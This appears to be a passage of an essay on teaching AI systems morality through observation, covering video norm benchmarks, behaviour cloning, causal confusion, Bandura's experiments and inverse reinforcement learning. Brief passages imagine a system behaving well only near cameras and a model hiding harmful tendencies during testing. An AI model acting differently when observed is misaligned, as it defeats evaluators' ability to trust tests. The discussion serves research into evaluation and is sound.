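Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, also measured the effect of shared concepts. They compared how similar various actions seemed to people and to language models, then gave these similarity judgements to simulated learners. At each of 1,000 steps, a learner chose one of ten described actions and received a score based on human moral ratings. Learners with more human-like judgements learned faster and chose fewer harmful actions in the process. Such a learner, if penalised for stealing sweets, should also avoid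 actions that people would consider similar. The experiment supports the importance of shared concepts, but it doesn't test learning by observation, because the learners received feedback on written descriptions. Wynn and colleagues call agreement with human similarity judgements helpful but not sufficient.

### How well models judge conduct on video

In *EgoNormia*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images or video frames, can tell what a person ought to do next. They took 1,077 clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video, and wrote 1,853 multiple-choice questions with the help of a model. At least two people checked every question. In one clip, a hiker's companion has a boot stuck in the mud. The hiker could step in to help, stay back and offer encouragement, or find another route. The best answer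 is to move to dry ground and let the companion hold on.

A model had to choose both the right action and the right reason for it. People did so 92.4 percent of the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 53.9 percent of the time. Always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3 percent. On 200 questions that five people had checked, Gemini scored 64.7 percent. The researchers examined the models' reasoning on 100 sample tasks and attributed more than 70 percent of errors to poor judgement about norms and less than 25 percent to misperceiving the scene.

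However, when Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed the answer key in *NoRA*, they found that people often disagreed with it, mainly because it gave too little weight to safety and coordination. For a clip of somebody mowing a lawn, the listed answer was to rake up the clippings, although the obvious next step was to keep mowing. Li and colleagues also object to the multiple-choice format, because people don't get a list of options in real life.

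Li and colleagues' own test uses 1,420 clips and asks models to propose actions and link each one to visible facts and reasons. The score is the cube root of the product of three marks, for actions, facts and links, so a failure on any one of them lowers it sharply. GPT-5.2 did best of 12 models, with 0.385 out of 1. The score measures agreement with a reference answer, which may leave out reasonable actions. When three people each proposed a single action for 30 of the clips, their average agreement with the reference on that action was only 0.257. They warn against treating this as a fair comparison of people and models, but it does make the models' low scores poor evidence of incompetence.

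Choosing an acceptable answer is also easier than behaving acceptably while pursuing another goal. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) placed models in 550 simulated scenes and gave them ordinary goals, such as getting an object or crossing a road. Each goal had an acceptable route and an unacceptable one, and the instructions did not mention the relevant norm. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all recent though no longer the newest, reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 percent. When the researchers stated the rule, compliance rose to 63.8 percent. In scenes with private rooms, compliance rose from 0.7 to 71.3 percent.

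The models evidently could follow many of these rules, so Zhao and colleagues tested what kind of help Gemini 3 Pro needed. Adding five general norms from a large database raised compliance only from 21.6 to 24.5 percent. Adding a written description of the relevant facts in the scene, without any rule, raised it to 67.1 percent. The model had the picture in both conditions, but apparently failed to pick out the relevant facts without the description.

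This result seems to conflict with EgoNormia, where perception caused few of the errors. The two are compatible if there is a step between seeing an object and reasoning about it. A model may correctly report a closed door and a name plate without treating them as a reason to knock. Some researchers could count that as a failure of judgement and others as a failure to notice. Either way, the failure is serious for a system that learns by observation, because it won't connect a visitor's knock with the name plate.

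A learner also has to keep track of whose action it is watching. On a tram, a system might see a clerk take a wallet from a passenger and conclude that it should take wallets from passengers. In *EgoGapBench*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found similar errors when they showed models photographs and asked what someone standing at the camera's position should do. In a baseball photograph taken from behind home plate, the right answer was the umpire's job, but a model chose to bat, as the player in the photograph was doing. One human annotator scored 94.5 percent on a sample of the questions, and the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 66.1 percent on the full set. On questions where the right answer was to do something rather than watch or wait, it scored only 50.9 percent.

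Jung and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on more first-person video, and all five scored worse, with one falling from 51.7 to 18.4 percent. The researchers suspect that such video teaches models to rely on seeing the camera wearer's hands, which were absent from the study's photographs. The result suggests that more footage alone may not fix the problem, although training on purpose-built examples did help.

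Local norms add to the difficulty. *NormViz* (2026) tested 21 models on judging how acceptable the behaviour in an image was in a named country, and the best model scored only 25.3 percent on the main grouped measure. EgoNormia gives little information about how norms differ between countries, because all its annotators were from the United States.

### What a record of conduct leaves out

Omissions are easy to miss or misread. If forty people walk past a bag on a bench without taking it, a camera records forty people walking. Leaving the bag alone is conduct only if they noticed it and could have taken it. Rane and colleagues warn against inferring that people who never applied for financial support don't want it, since they may not know they are eligible. Similarly, a woman who walks past a man lying on the grass may be callous, or she may think he is asleep.

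Temptation is even harder to see. One of the forty people may have badly wanted the bag and decided against taking it, while another never considered it, but they look the same on video. An AI that saw only the result could learn that people usually leave bags alone, but not how hard that was for some of them or what they told themselves.

Private acts are missing from video because people lie, read each other's messages and give money anonymously where nobody is filming, and they tend to behave better when somebody is. Short clips also leave out most of the history between people. *VideoNorms* (2025) uses 15-second clips from American and Chinese shows, each with a single social interaction, and models did about as well with 8 frames as with 32. Such clips are convenient for testing, but they mostly show scripted behaviour.

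Emergencies hardly appear in these datasets. Ego4D contains roughly 3,000 hours of video from around the world, which is about six months of one person's waking life. If a person witnesses a serious emergency once in ten years, a random sample of that length has about a one in twenty chance of including one. The clips in EgoNormia come from about 100 settings and show people exercising, shopping, doing housework and moving furniture. A system can learn about taking turns and keeping its distance from such scenes, but they are poor material for learning when to run into a burning house.

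Requiring consent makes the record more selective. Rezaei and colleagues report that Ego4D's licence permits academic research, that the videos contain no personally identifiable information, and that their own annotators gave informed consent to the labelling work. Li and colleagues say they use the footage under the original collection's access, consent and licensing conditions. But a licence to use a recording doesn't show that a stranger filmed in public agreed to appear in it. Stricter consent rules would protect such people, but would also remove much of the conduct that a moral learner most needs to see, because few thieves would agree to the use of footage that shows them stealing. Zhao and colleagues avoided the privacy problem by using simulated scenes, but the designers of those scenes decide what everybody does.

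### What watching adds to reading

Language models have already been trained on many descriptions of human conduct, so supporters of teaching by observation have to explain what video would add. EgoNormia allows a partial comparison, because Rezaei and colleagues tested several models under three conditions: with the question alone, with a written description of the scene, and with the video frames. The figures are the percentage of questions on which a model chose both the right action and the right reason.

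| Model | Question only | Written description | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2 | 30.7 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2 | 14.7 | 41.7 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 15.3 | 32.7 | 15.1 |

Rezaei and colleagues conclude that language is fundamentally limited in capturing things like distance, movement and visible emotion. The first three models' results fit that conclusion, but InternVL did better with text. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is fairly weak at writing, also produced all the descriptions, so they show its limits rather than those of language. And o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 41.5 percent from the same descriptions, so they contained information that the other models failed to use. The comparison supports little more than the claim that seeing a scene can help.

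Video includes everyday conduct that writers leave out, such as how long people wait before interrupting or how far they stand from someone at a cash machine. Writing supplies much of what video misses. A diary can record a temptation its author resisted, a novel can give a thief's reasons, and newspapers report emergencies far more often than most people encounter them. These accounts can be false or self-serving, but a system that learned from both video and writing could check one against the other. Because writing mixes conduct with judgement, the system would be relying partly on testimony to understand the conduct it saw.

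## Copying what people do

Once a system can tell what people are doing, the simplest way for it to use that information is to copy them. Behaviour cloning trains a system to do this, and engineers have applied it to driving, robot control and computer games. It requires only a record of what somebody did in each situation, without a theory of what people value or a list of rules.

### How behaviour cloning works

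The developer first splits the record into pairs of a situation, s, and the action, a, that the demonstrator took in it. For the woman on the tram, the situation in one pair might be an unattended wallet, and the action picking it up. In the next pair, the situation might be a wallet with a name in it, and the action carrying it to the lost property office, but neither pair includes her reasons.

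The developer then sets up a policy, π, with adjustable values, θ. In every situation, the policy gives each possible action a probability. Training changes θ to make this sum as large as possible:

log π_θ(a₁ | s₁) + log π_θ(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π_θ(aₙ | sₙ)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrator's action. The penalty for a pair is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9 and 6.9 if it was 0.001, so the largest penalties come from giving a very low probability to something a person did.

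After training, the system calculates the probability of each possible action in a new situation, then either picks an action at random according to those probabilities or takes the most probable one. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so a system trained only on examples involving wallets will still produce an answer for a purse.

Suppose the record contains ten people who each found a wallet, in situations the system can't tell apart. Nine handed it in and one kept it. If p is the probability of handing it in, training maximizes 9 log p + log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.9. A system that draws its actions from these probabilities will therefore keep about one wallet in ten. The procedure doesn't mark the tenth person's action as a mistake. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the theory of this kind of training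 doesn't assume the demonstrator acts well, and that success means doing about as well as the demonstrator. Pre-training a language model follows the same procedure, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action.

### How small errors add up

The training sum covers only situations that the demonstrator encountered. Once the system acts for itself, its actions help determine what it encounters next, and one error can lead to a situation the record does not cover. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can worsen the system's performance.

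Let ε be the clone's average error rate per step in the situations the demonstrator encounters, and let T be the number of steps in the task. Each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. If errors never led to further errors, the clone's expected total penalty would ideally exceed the demonstrator's by at most εT. Because errors can lead to further errors, Ross and Bagnell's limit is εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the first limit is 0.1 and the second is 10.

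An extreme case shows where the square comes from. Suppose that, in familiar situations, the clone averages one error per 1,000 steps and errs only on the first step of each 100-step run. It then has a 10 percent chance of an error on that step. If that error leads to unfamiliar situations in which the clone gets everything wrong, one run in ten contains 100 errors, and the expected number per run is 10. If the first error were equally likely at every step, the expected number would be about 5, which is still far more than 0.1.

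Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart only by copying a human player's laps. It kept falling off the track, which floats in space. More laps of good driving did not help, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., a program trained to copy a planning program often got stuck against obstacles. The planning program always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the copy had no example of what to do right next to one.

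An AI system that copies careful, honest people may learn very little about admitting mistakes, because those people make few of them. Suppose an assistant trained to copy scrupulous bookkeepers gives a client a wrong figure, and the client relies on it. The bookkeepers were rarely in that situation. In the most similar cases on record, they stood by figures that were correct, so the assistant stands by its figure too.

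Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer trains a first clone on the demonstrator's record, lets it act, and collects the situations it gets into. The demonstrator gives the right action for each situation. The developer adds these answers to the record, trains a new clone on everything, and repeats the process. On the kart track, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 situations, and after 15 rounds the program no longer fell off.

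The aim is a low error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches. If that rate is ε, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. In the earlier example, if u is at most 3, the limit falls from 10 to 0.3. If a single mistake can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. Some moral mistakes are like this because they can't be undone, such as revealing a secret.

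DAgger also does not learn from observation alone. The demonstrator has to say what to do in situations they did not create, which is testimony, and the answers are also feedback because they correct the learner's behaviour. The half-trained clone has to make mistakes as it learns, which is harmless when a kart falls off a track but could hurt people if a household robot practises on them.

More recent theory is kinder to plain cloning. Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy can grow in proportion to the length of the task, rather than its square. Their proof requires several conditions:

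- Training uses the logarithmic sum above.
- The demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation.
- The demonstrator's policy is among those that the system could learn.
- The system uses the same adjustable values at every step.

This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's result, which takes the error rate per step as given, whereas Foster and colleagues analyse whole runs of behaviour. Foster and colleagues also trained clones on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With scores adjusted for task length, the clones fell no further behind the demonstrator on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

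Moral conduct fits these conditions badly. A person may stop to help a stranger on Monday and walk past one on Friday. Foster and colleagues show that the square generally comes back for demonstrators who vary like this, although it can disappear again under a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes. The condition on learnable policies also fails if the demonstrator acts on something the system cannot perceive, such as knowing whose bag is on the bench. Foster and colleagues think DAgger-style methods probably have real advantages in practice that current theory is too coarse to explain.

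### Learning the wrong cause

A clone can match every recorded action and still respond to the wrong thing. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian the driver is braking for. The network then fails when it drives, because the light it relies on comes on only after it brakes. If the developer covers the dashboard in the training images, the same network learns to respond to the pedestrian.

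An unusual symptom of causal confusion is that extra information makes the clone worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving experiment in the video game GTA V, in which some clones also received a history of the car's recent positions. These clones predicted unseen demonstrations better than clones without the history, so a developer who checked only the predictions would have chosen them. But they covered only about half the distance (144.92 against 268.95) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38), though the number of collisions varied widely.

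*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a widespread form of this, the copycat problem, in which the clone learns to repeat its previous action. For example, a video at ten frames per second might show a woman who watches somebody struggle with a pram for 20 seconds and then helps for 10. Repeating the previous action would be wrong in only one of the 300 frames, the one in which she steps forward. A system that followed this rule would score over 99 percent on the video, but it would keep watching and never help.

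Causal confusion about morality could be hard to detect. If everyone in the record who returned a wallet did so near a security camera, a system trained to copy them might learn to return wallets only near cameras. It would pass any test that took place near those cameras.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy starts with a network that can ignore any combination of features in the scene, so that each combination gives a different policy. They then find out which combination works, either by running the policies and scoring the results or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. The 30 features they used for the game Pong allow over a billion combinations, so they estimated how much each feature mattered instead of trying every combination. The method correctly kept the ball and paddles and discarded an irrelevant number they had added to the screen. However, asking the expert did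 not work on the Atari games, and the researchers tested the remedy only in fairly simple settings.

Other researchers have looked for remedies that need less help from an expert. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, change a task's starting conditions, which is easy with a simulated robot arm but harder in everyday situations such as a person finding a wallet. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators look. Gaze might show whether the woman on the tram glanced at the camera, but not what she thought about it. Switching from demonstrations to feedback does not fully solve the problem, since the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that systems trained on people's preferences between pairs of behaviours also became causally confused, even with large numbers of comparisons.

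### Copying faults and surpassing the teachers

Better causal reasoning would not stop a clone from copying faults. If people keep wallets because they want the money, a clone that correctly identifies this motive will keep some too. Microsoft's chatbot Tay similarly learned to repeat its users' abuse. One response is to label the conduct. Nahian (2023), in *Practical AI Value Alignment Using Stories*, trained models to tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour in the children's comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*, then used their classifications as a reward alongside the one for completing a task. But the labels are testimony, so this system doesn't learn right from wrong by observing conduct alone.

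A clone can sometimes do better than the people it copies, however. Suppose three demonstrators choose between two actions in many different situations. Each of them gets 30 percent of the situations wrong, and one person's errors are unrelated to another's. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The majority of the three demonstrators is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time, although each one alone is right only 70 percent of the time. With eleven such demonstrators, the majority would be right about 92 percent of the time. A clone trained on all three that chose its actions at random from the probabilities it learned would also be right 70 percent of the time. If it always took the most probable action, it would follow the majority and be right 78.4 percent of the time.

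Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found this effect in chess. They trained networks similar to language models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The training data contained lists of moves but not the board or the rules. At a very low "temperature", a setting that makes a network almost always choose its most probable move, the network trained on players rated up to 1,000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1,300 both played at a level of about 1,500.

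Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Weak players often play reasonably until one serious blunder, and they blunder in different places, so choosing the most common move removes many of the blunders. The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, probably because their moves were less varied. Zhang and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a clone that draws its moves from the unaltered probabilities cannot outperform its best demonstrator. They say the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a network can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

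Following the majority does not remove a prejudice that all the demonstrators share. If all three refuse to help foreigners, the majority always refuses, and adding a hundred demonstrators with the same prejudice would change nothing. Always taking the most probable action can also make a common fault universal. If six people in ten return a wallet, the clone returns every wallet, but if only four in ten do, it returns none. In chess, the results of games show whether following the majority was a good idea. Morality has no such test, and counting what people do cannot provide one if there is an is-ought gap, which means that facts alone cannot establish what should be done.

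### What children learn without showing it

Children also copy bad behaviour, and the best-known evidence comes from experiments with an inflatable doll. In *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) studied 72 children at Stanford University's nursery school, averaging four years and four months old, and divided them into three groups of 24. One group saw an adult attack the doll, another saw an adult play quietly with construction toys, and the third saw no adult model.

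The aggressive adult punched the doll, which children might do anyway, but also did things children were unlikely to invent, such as sitting on it and punching its nose, hitting it on the head with a mallet, and kicking it around the room while saying things like "Sock him in the nose." The child sat in another corner making pictures and could not join in. After ten minutes, the experimenter took the child to another building, offered attractive toys and then took them away, so that every child would be a little annoyed. The child then spent 20 minutes in a room with a smaller doll, a mallet and other toys, without the adult model.

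Of the 24 children who had seen the attack, 22 copied some of the unusual acts, and children in the other groups rarely did anything similar. About a third also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, such as "He sure is a tough fella", which no child in the other groups said. Nobody had rewarded the children for copying, and they had not practised. The experiment is weak evidence about violence towards people, because the toy is a natural target. Ordinary punching of the doll did not differ reliably between the groups, so the clearest effect was on which aggressive acts the children used.

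In a second study, published in 1965, Bandura varied what happened to the adult after the attack. Some children saw the adult rewarded, some saw the adult punished, and some saw no consequences. The punishment was a scolding and a spanking, according to CUNY's *Observational Learning (Modeling)*. The children were then alone with the doll, without instructions, and those who had seen the punishment copied less. But when the experimenters offered juice and candy for copying the adult, these children copied just as much as the others, so they had already learned the acts. UTEP's *Albert Bandura* distinguishes learning a behaviour from performing it. In Bandura's view, a reward can bring out a behaviour but isn't necessary for learning it.

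Without Bandura's second test, which offered the children juice and candy, an observer would have wrongly concluded that seeing the punishment had kept them from learning. Developers could make the same mistake with an AI system. A language model trained on thousands of accounts of fraud may never attempt it during testing, but it can still write a convincing swindler in a story. The comparison is imperfect, because the children presumably expected a scolding, while later training may only have made certain outputs improbable. Improbable outputs are also easy to miss. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing it, but it would happen about 100 times in a million conversations. Bandura's second test suggests that developers should also give a system a reason to misbehave and see what it does.

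The children had learned what the adult did and, separately, what came of it, so they could change their behaviour when the incentives changed. Behaviour cloning leaves out the consequences and produces only a policy, which cannot adjust in this way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this limitation as a reason to infer the demonstrator's reward function instead.

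## Inferring the values behind what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain recorded behavior, such as a commuter handing in lost wallets. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, learning behavior from a given reward function.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes two reasons for inferring a reward function. An engineer may only want a machine to perform a task well, in which case it doesn't matter whether the inferred values are the demonstrator's. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proves that its algorithm performs nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. The other reason is to find out what a person actually wants. Moral learning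 requires this more demanding use, because the learner has to apply the person's values in situations that nobody demonstrated.

### From choices to a reward function

To infer values from actions, an observer needs an assumption about how people's values lead them to act. The simplest is that people always choose the best available option, but then the observer has no way to make sense of an occasional slip. Most IRL methods assume instead that people are more likely to choose better options without always doing so. In a common version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person takes action a in situation s is proportional to

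exp(β × Q(s, a))

Q is the long-run value of the action, meaning its immediate reward plus the later rewards the person can expect if she goes on to act well. The number β describes how reliably she chooses the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost never picks the worse option.

Suppose someone shares her lunch with a colleague on 60 percent of the days when he has none, and keeps it all on the other 40 percent. The odds of sharing are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Under this model, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in value:

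β × (value of sharing − value of keeping) = ln 1.5 = 0.405

If β is 1, she prefers sharing by 0.405. In the lost wallet example, where each minute of delay subtracted 0.2, that would be worth about two minutes of her time. If β is 10, the preference is only 0.0405, or about 12 seconds. If β is −1, she prefers keeping her lunch by 0.405 but tends to choose what she likes less. All three descriptions fit her conduct equally well, because the 60 percent determines only the product of β and the strength of her preference.

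Real tasks involve many situations, so a program has to search for the reward function. It starts with a guess, predicts how someone with those values would behave, and compares the prediction with the record. In maximum entropy methods, the program raises the reward for situations that people reached more often than predicted and lowers it for those they reached less often, repeating this until the predictions match the record. One of these methods, maximum causal entropy IRL, was the most popular form of IRL in 2022 (Gleave and Toyer, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

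### Learning altruism from a cooking game

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, PLOS One, 2025) is the most direct test of IRL as a way to teach a machine moral behaviour. The researchers compare their system to a child who picks up the values of the surrounding culture. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to share more than the White participants, because earlier research had described Latino Americans as more oriented towards the group.

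Participants played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs cook onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen. Each soup needs three onions and earns the chef who delivers it 10 points. The chef on the left has a shorter walk to the onions and can put one on a "cooperation bridge" for the other chef, but this takes time that could go towards another soup.

Each participant played three 60-second rounds, on the left in the first and third and on the right in the second. Participants did not know that the other chef was a computer program. When the program played on the right, it called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so sharing varied widely within both groups.

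In the second round, the program helped half of the participants and ignored the rest. Those it helped shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. The difference between White and Latino participants was statistically significant only in the first round. So one minute of being helped changed the behavior from which the agents were supposed to learn a culture's values.

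Oliveira and colleagues trained their agents only on first-round data. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short traces, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it in the pot or on the bridge. In 476 of them, or 16 percent, the player gave the onion to the other chef. A neural network learned a reward function from 18 numbers describing each moment of the game, such as the chef's position and whether an onion was on the bridge. The researchers trained one agent on each group's traces, and two more on traces in which players always or never shared.

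An earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), gives the main learned values, scaled so that having onions in one's own pot is worth 1. It also gives a "sharing ratio" for each agent, the average learned reward along a sharing route divided by the average along a cooking route.

| Learned from | Other chef has an onion | Onion on the bridge | Sharing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
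| White participants | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

The agents trained on never sharing and always sharing had ratios of 0.43 and 0.78. The four agents rank in the expected order, but the gaps between their ratios are odd. White participants did share, yet the agent trained on them scored almost the same as the one trained on never sharing. Rewards need not be proportional to behaviour, so this isn't necessarily an error, but it makes the ratio a poor measure of how generous a group is.

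The researchers then applied the learned rewards to six new kitchens without further training. In three, sharing took fewer steps than cooking, in two it took more, and in one it took about the same number. The agent trained on Latino participants had the higher sharing ratio in all six. This is some evidence that the learned values carry over to new layouts. However, the ratio measures how much reward the agent assigns to sharing, not how many onions it hands over. The comparison also didn't include a behaviour clone, so it doesn't show that inferring values works better than copying.

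In the last test, an agent chooses at each step whether to donate 1 unit of money to another agent. The first agent starts with 5 units and the other with 2, and each loses 1 or 2 units at every step. The first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units every 6, 8 or 10 steps, while the other gets only 2. On average, the first agent earns 1.25 units per step and loses 1.2, so it has little to spare. The agent with values learned from Latino participants donated more often than the one with values learned from White participants. Both tended to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had run out.

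This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers did the important part of the generalisation by hand. They matched "other agent has onion" in the kitchen to "other agent has the resource" in the new task, and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource". They then copied the rewards across (0.27 and 0.08 for the other agent, 1 for oneself) and added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. An agent that gets more than three times as much reward when the other has money will tend to donate more. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge the manual mapping and say that hand-made features can introduce bias. They also had no data on how people behave in the donation task, so nobody knows whether Latino participants would give more.

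The human data have limits too. Participants received a fixed payment whatever their score, so they lost only points by sharing, and the researchers suggest that losing money might have changed the difference between the groups. They did not ask what participants believed about the other chef or intended by sharing. The groups also differed in gender, with women making up 78 percent of the White group and 52 percent of the Latino group, and the researchers found that gender and political leaning also influenced sharing. According to the 2023 version, a model with gender, age, race and politics explained only 8 percent of the variation in sharing. An agent that assumed each user matched their group's average would therefore be wrong about many of them.

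The experiment shows that a program can infer a group's average tendency from its conduct, express it as numbers that people can inspect, and use it in a changed setting. But the researchers gave every agent a short list of things it could value, and they assumed that players who shared wanted the other chef to have an onion.

### Many reward functions fit the same conduct

Without such assumptions, many different values could explain the same conduct. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified this as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the paper that introduced the first IRL algorithms. For example, a reward function that gives zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it is compatible with anything a person does, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that most clearly separates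 the observed behaviour from worse alternatives. They offered this as a heuristic, which is not guaranteed to find the person's real values.

Boltzmann rationality rules out the zero function in the lunch example, because someone with no preference would share half the time instead of 60 percent. Other ambiguities survive, and one of them comes from moving a reward to an earlier or later moment. Suppose each step's delay reduces the worth of a reward by a tenth, so the discount rate γ is 0.9. Take any reward function for the commuter and change it as follows:

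- Add 3.6 when she picks up a wallet.
- Subtract 0.4 for each further step she holds it.
- Subtract 4 when she lets go of it.

If she picks up a wallet and hands it in at the next step, the 4 points deducted for handing it in count as 3.6 when measured from the moment she picked it up, so the changes cancel out. They also cancel if she holds it longer. The general rule, called potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to s′. Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each situation, and here it is 4 for holding a wallet and 0 otherwise.

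No amount of watching her in this setting could distinguish the original reward function from the altered one. This ambiguity is harmless until somebody gives the altered function to a machine with a different discount rate. If the machine values a reward half as much for each step of delay, picking up a wallet and dropping it again is worth 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, so the machine might do this over and over.

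Watching people in different circumstances can remove some of this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, showed that an observer can recover the reward function two people share, up to an added constant, if the two discount the future differently or act in sufficiently different environments. Rolland and colleagues turned this into a condition that is easier to check. With two people and S possible situations, there are 2S unknowns, one long-run value for each person in each situation, and the observed choices supply equations connecting them. The observer can recover the reward function, again up to a constant, if and only if those equations fix all but one of the unknowns.

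The proof assumes that both people have the same reward function and act close to optimally. Both assumptions are doubtful for moral learning. If one person returns a wallet and another keeps it, their circumstances may have differed, or one may be more honest. The theorem applies only if the observer already knows that circumstances explain the difference.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of demonstrators is enough if the environment contains something, such as the weather, that changes independently of everything else, including what people do. A farmer may love rain or hate it, but she can't make it rain, so her choices show only how she responds to rain, not how much she likes it. Nor do they show how she feels about a war abroad that she can do nothing about. Such feelings can be an important part of a person's moral outlook even though they make no difference to her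 conduct. Restricting the reward function to a short list of features makes it easier to recover, but somebody has to choose the list, as the researchers did for the cooking game.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

The woman in the lunch example might instead prefer to keep her lunch and be bad at getting what she wants. This explanation is hard to rule out, even though it sounds absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

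They suppose that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even so, any reward function at all fits, if it comes with a suitable planner. Three of the resulting explanations are particularly empty:

- The person values nothing, and the planner simply produces this behaviour.
- The person values doing exactly what she does at each moment and is perfectly rational.
- The person values doing anything else and is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what she likes least.

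When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation must reproduce the whole policy, and each of the three empty ones needs only a few more lines of code than the policy itself. A sensible explanation of someone's values and mistakes must also include the size of each effect that influences their choices. In one study, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The simplest explanations are therefore likely to be the empty ones.

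A sensible explanation also has an opposite that is almost exactly as simple, in which every value is reversed and the planner pursues the reverse of the values it is given. Suppose the woman must now give up something worth 1 more point to share. With β = 1, the difference in value between sharing and keeping falls from 0.405 to −0.595, so she should share about 36 percent of the time. Now imagine a woman with β = −1 who prefers keeping her lunch by 0.405 and values the extra loss at +1. Her difference is +0.595, which becomes −0.595 when multiplied by β, so she also shares about 36 percent of the time. Further changes in the stakes would not distinguish the two women either.

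One weakness of the argument is that program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann respond that no reasonable language would do this, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. They also offer the claim that sensible explanations are more complex as a conjecture, supported mostly by examples. The argument about opposites doesn't depend on that conjecture, and is more worrying because a machine that reversed someone's values would do the most harm.

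People do work out what others want, and they often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these "normative assumptions". One might be that people generally dislike losing things, which is enough to rule out the second woman. Asking her what she wants would help only if we made a further assumption, because speech is behaviour too, and someone who always acts against her wishes might also say the opposite of what she means.

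Whether this refutes the claim that observation is enough depends on what a supporter counts as part of the learning method. If developers may build in assumptions about what people want and which actions are mistakes, a system could perhaps learn the rest by watching. But some of those assumptions are themselves moral or close to it. For example, if developers assume that a man who shouts at his children has lost his temper, rather than done what he wanted, they have supplied part of what the system was supposed to learn.

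### When the model of human choice is wrong

Developers have to assume something about how people choose, so it matters how much damage a wrong assumption does. Skalse and Abate analyzed this for the standard models, assuming an observer with unlimited data. They found that the Boltzmann model is the most robust to such errors. If people choose as it describes and the observer only has the wrong positive value for β, the inferred reward function still ranks all possible policies in the right order, which is not true of any other kind of error. The difference between β = 1 and β = 10 in the lunch example is therefore harmless, provided the observer scales everything the person values by the same amount.

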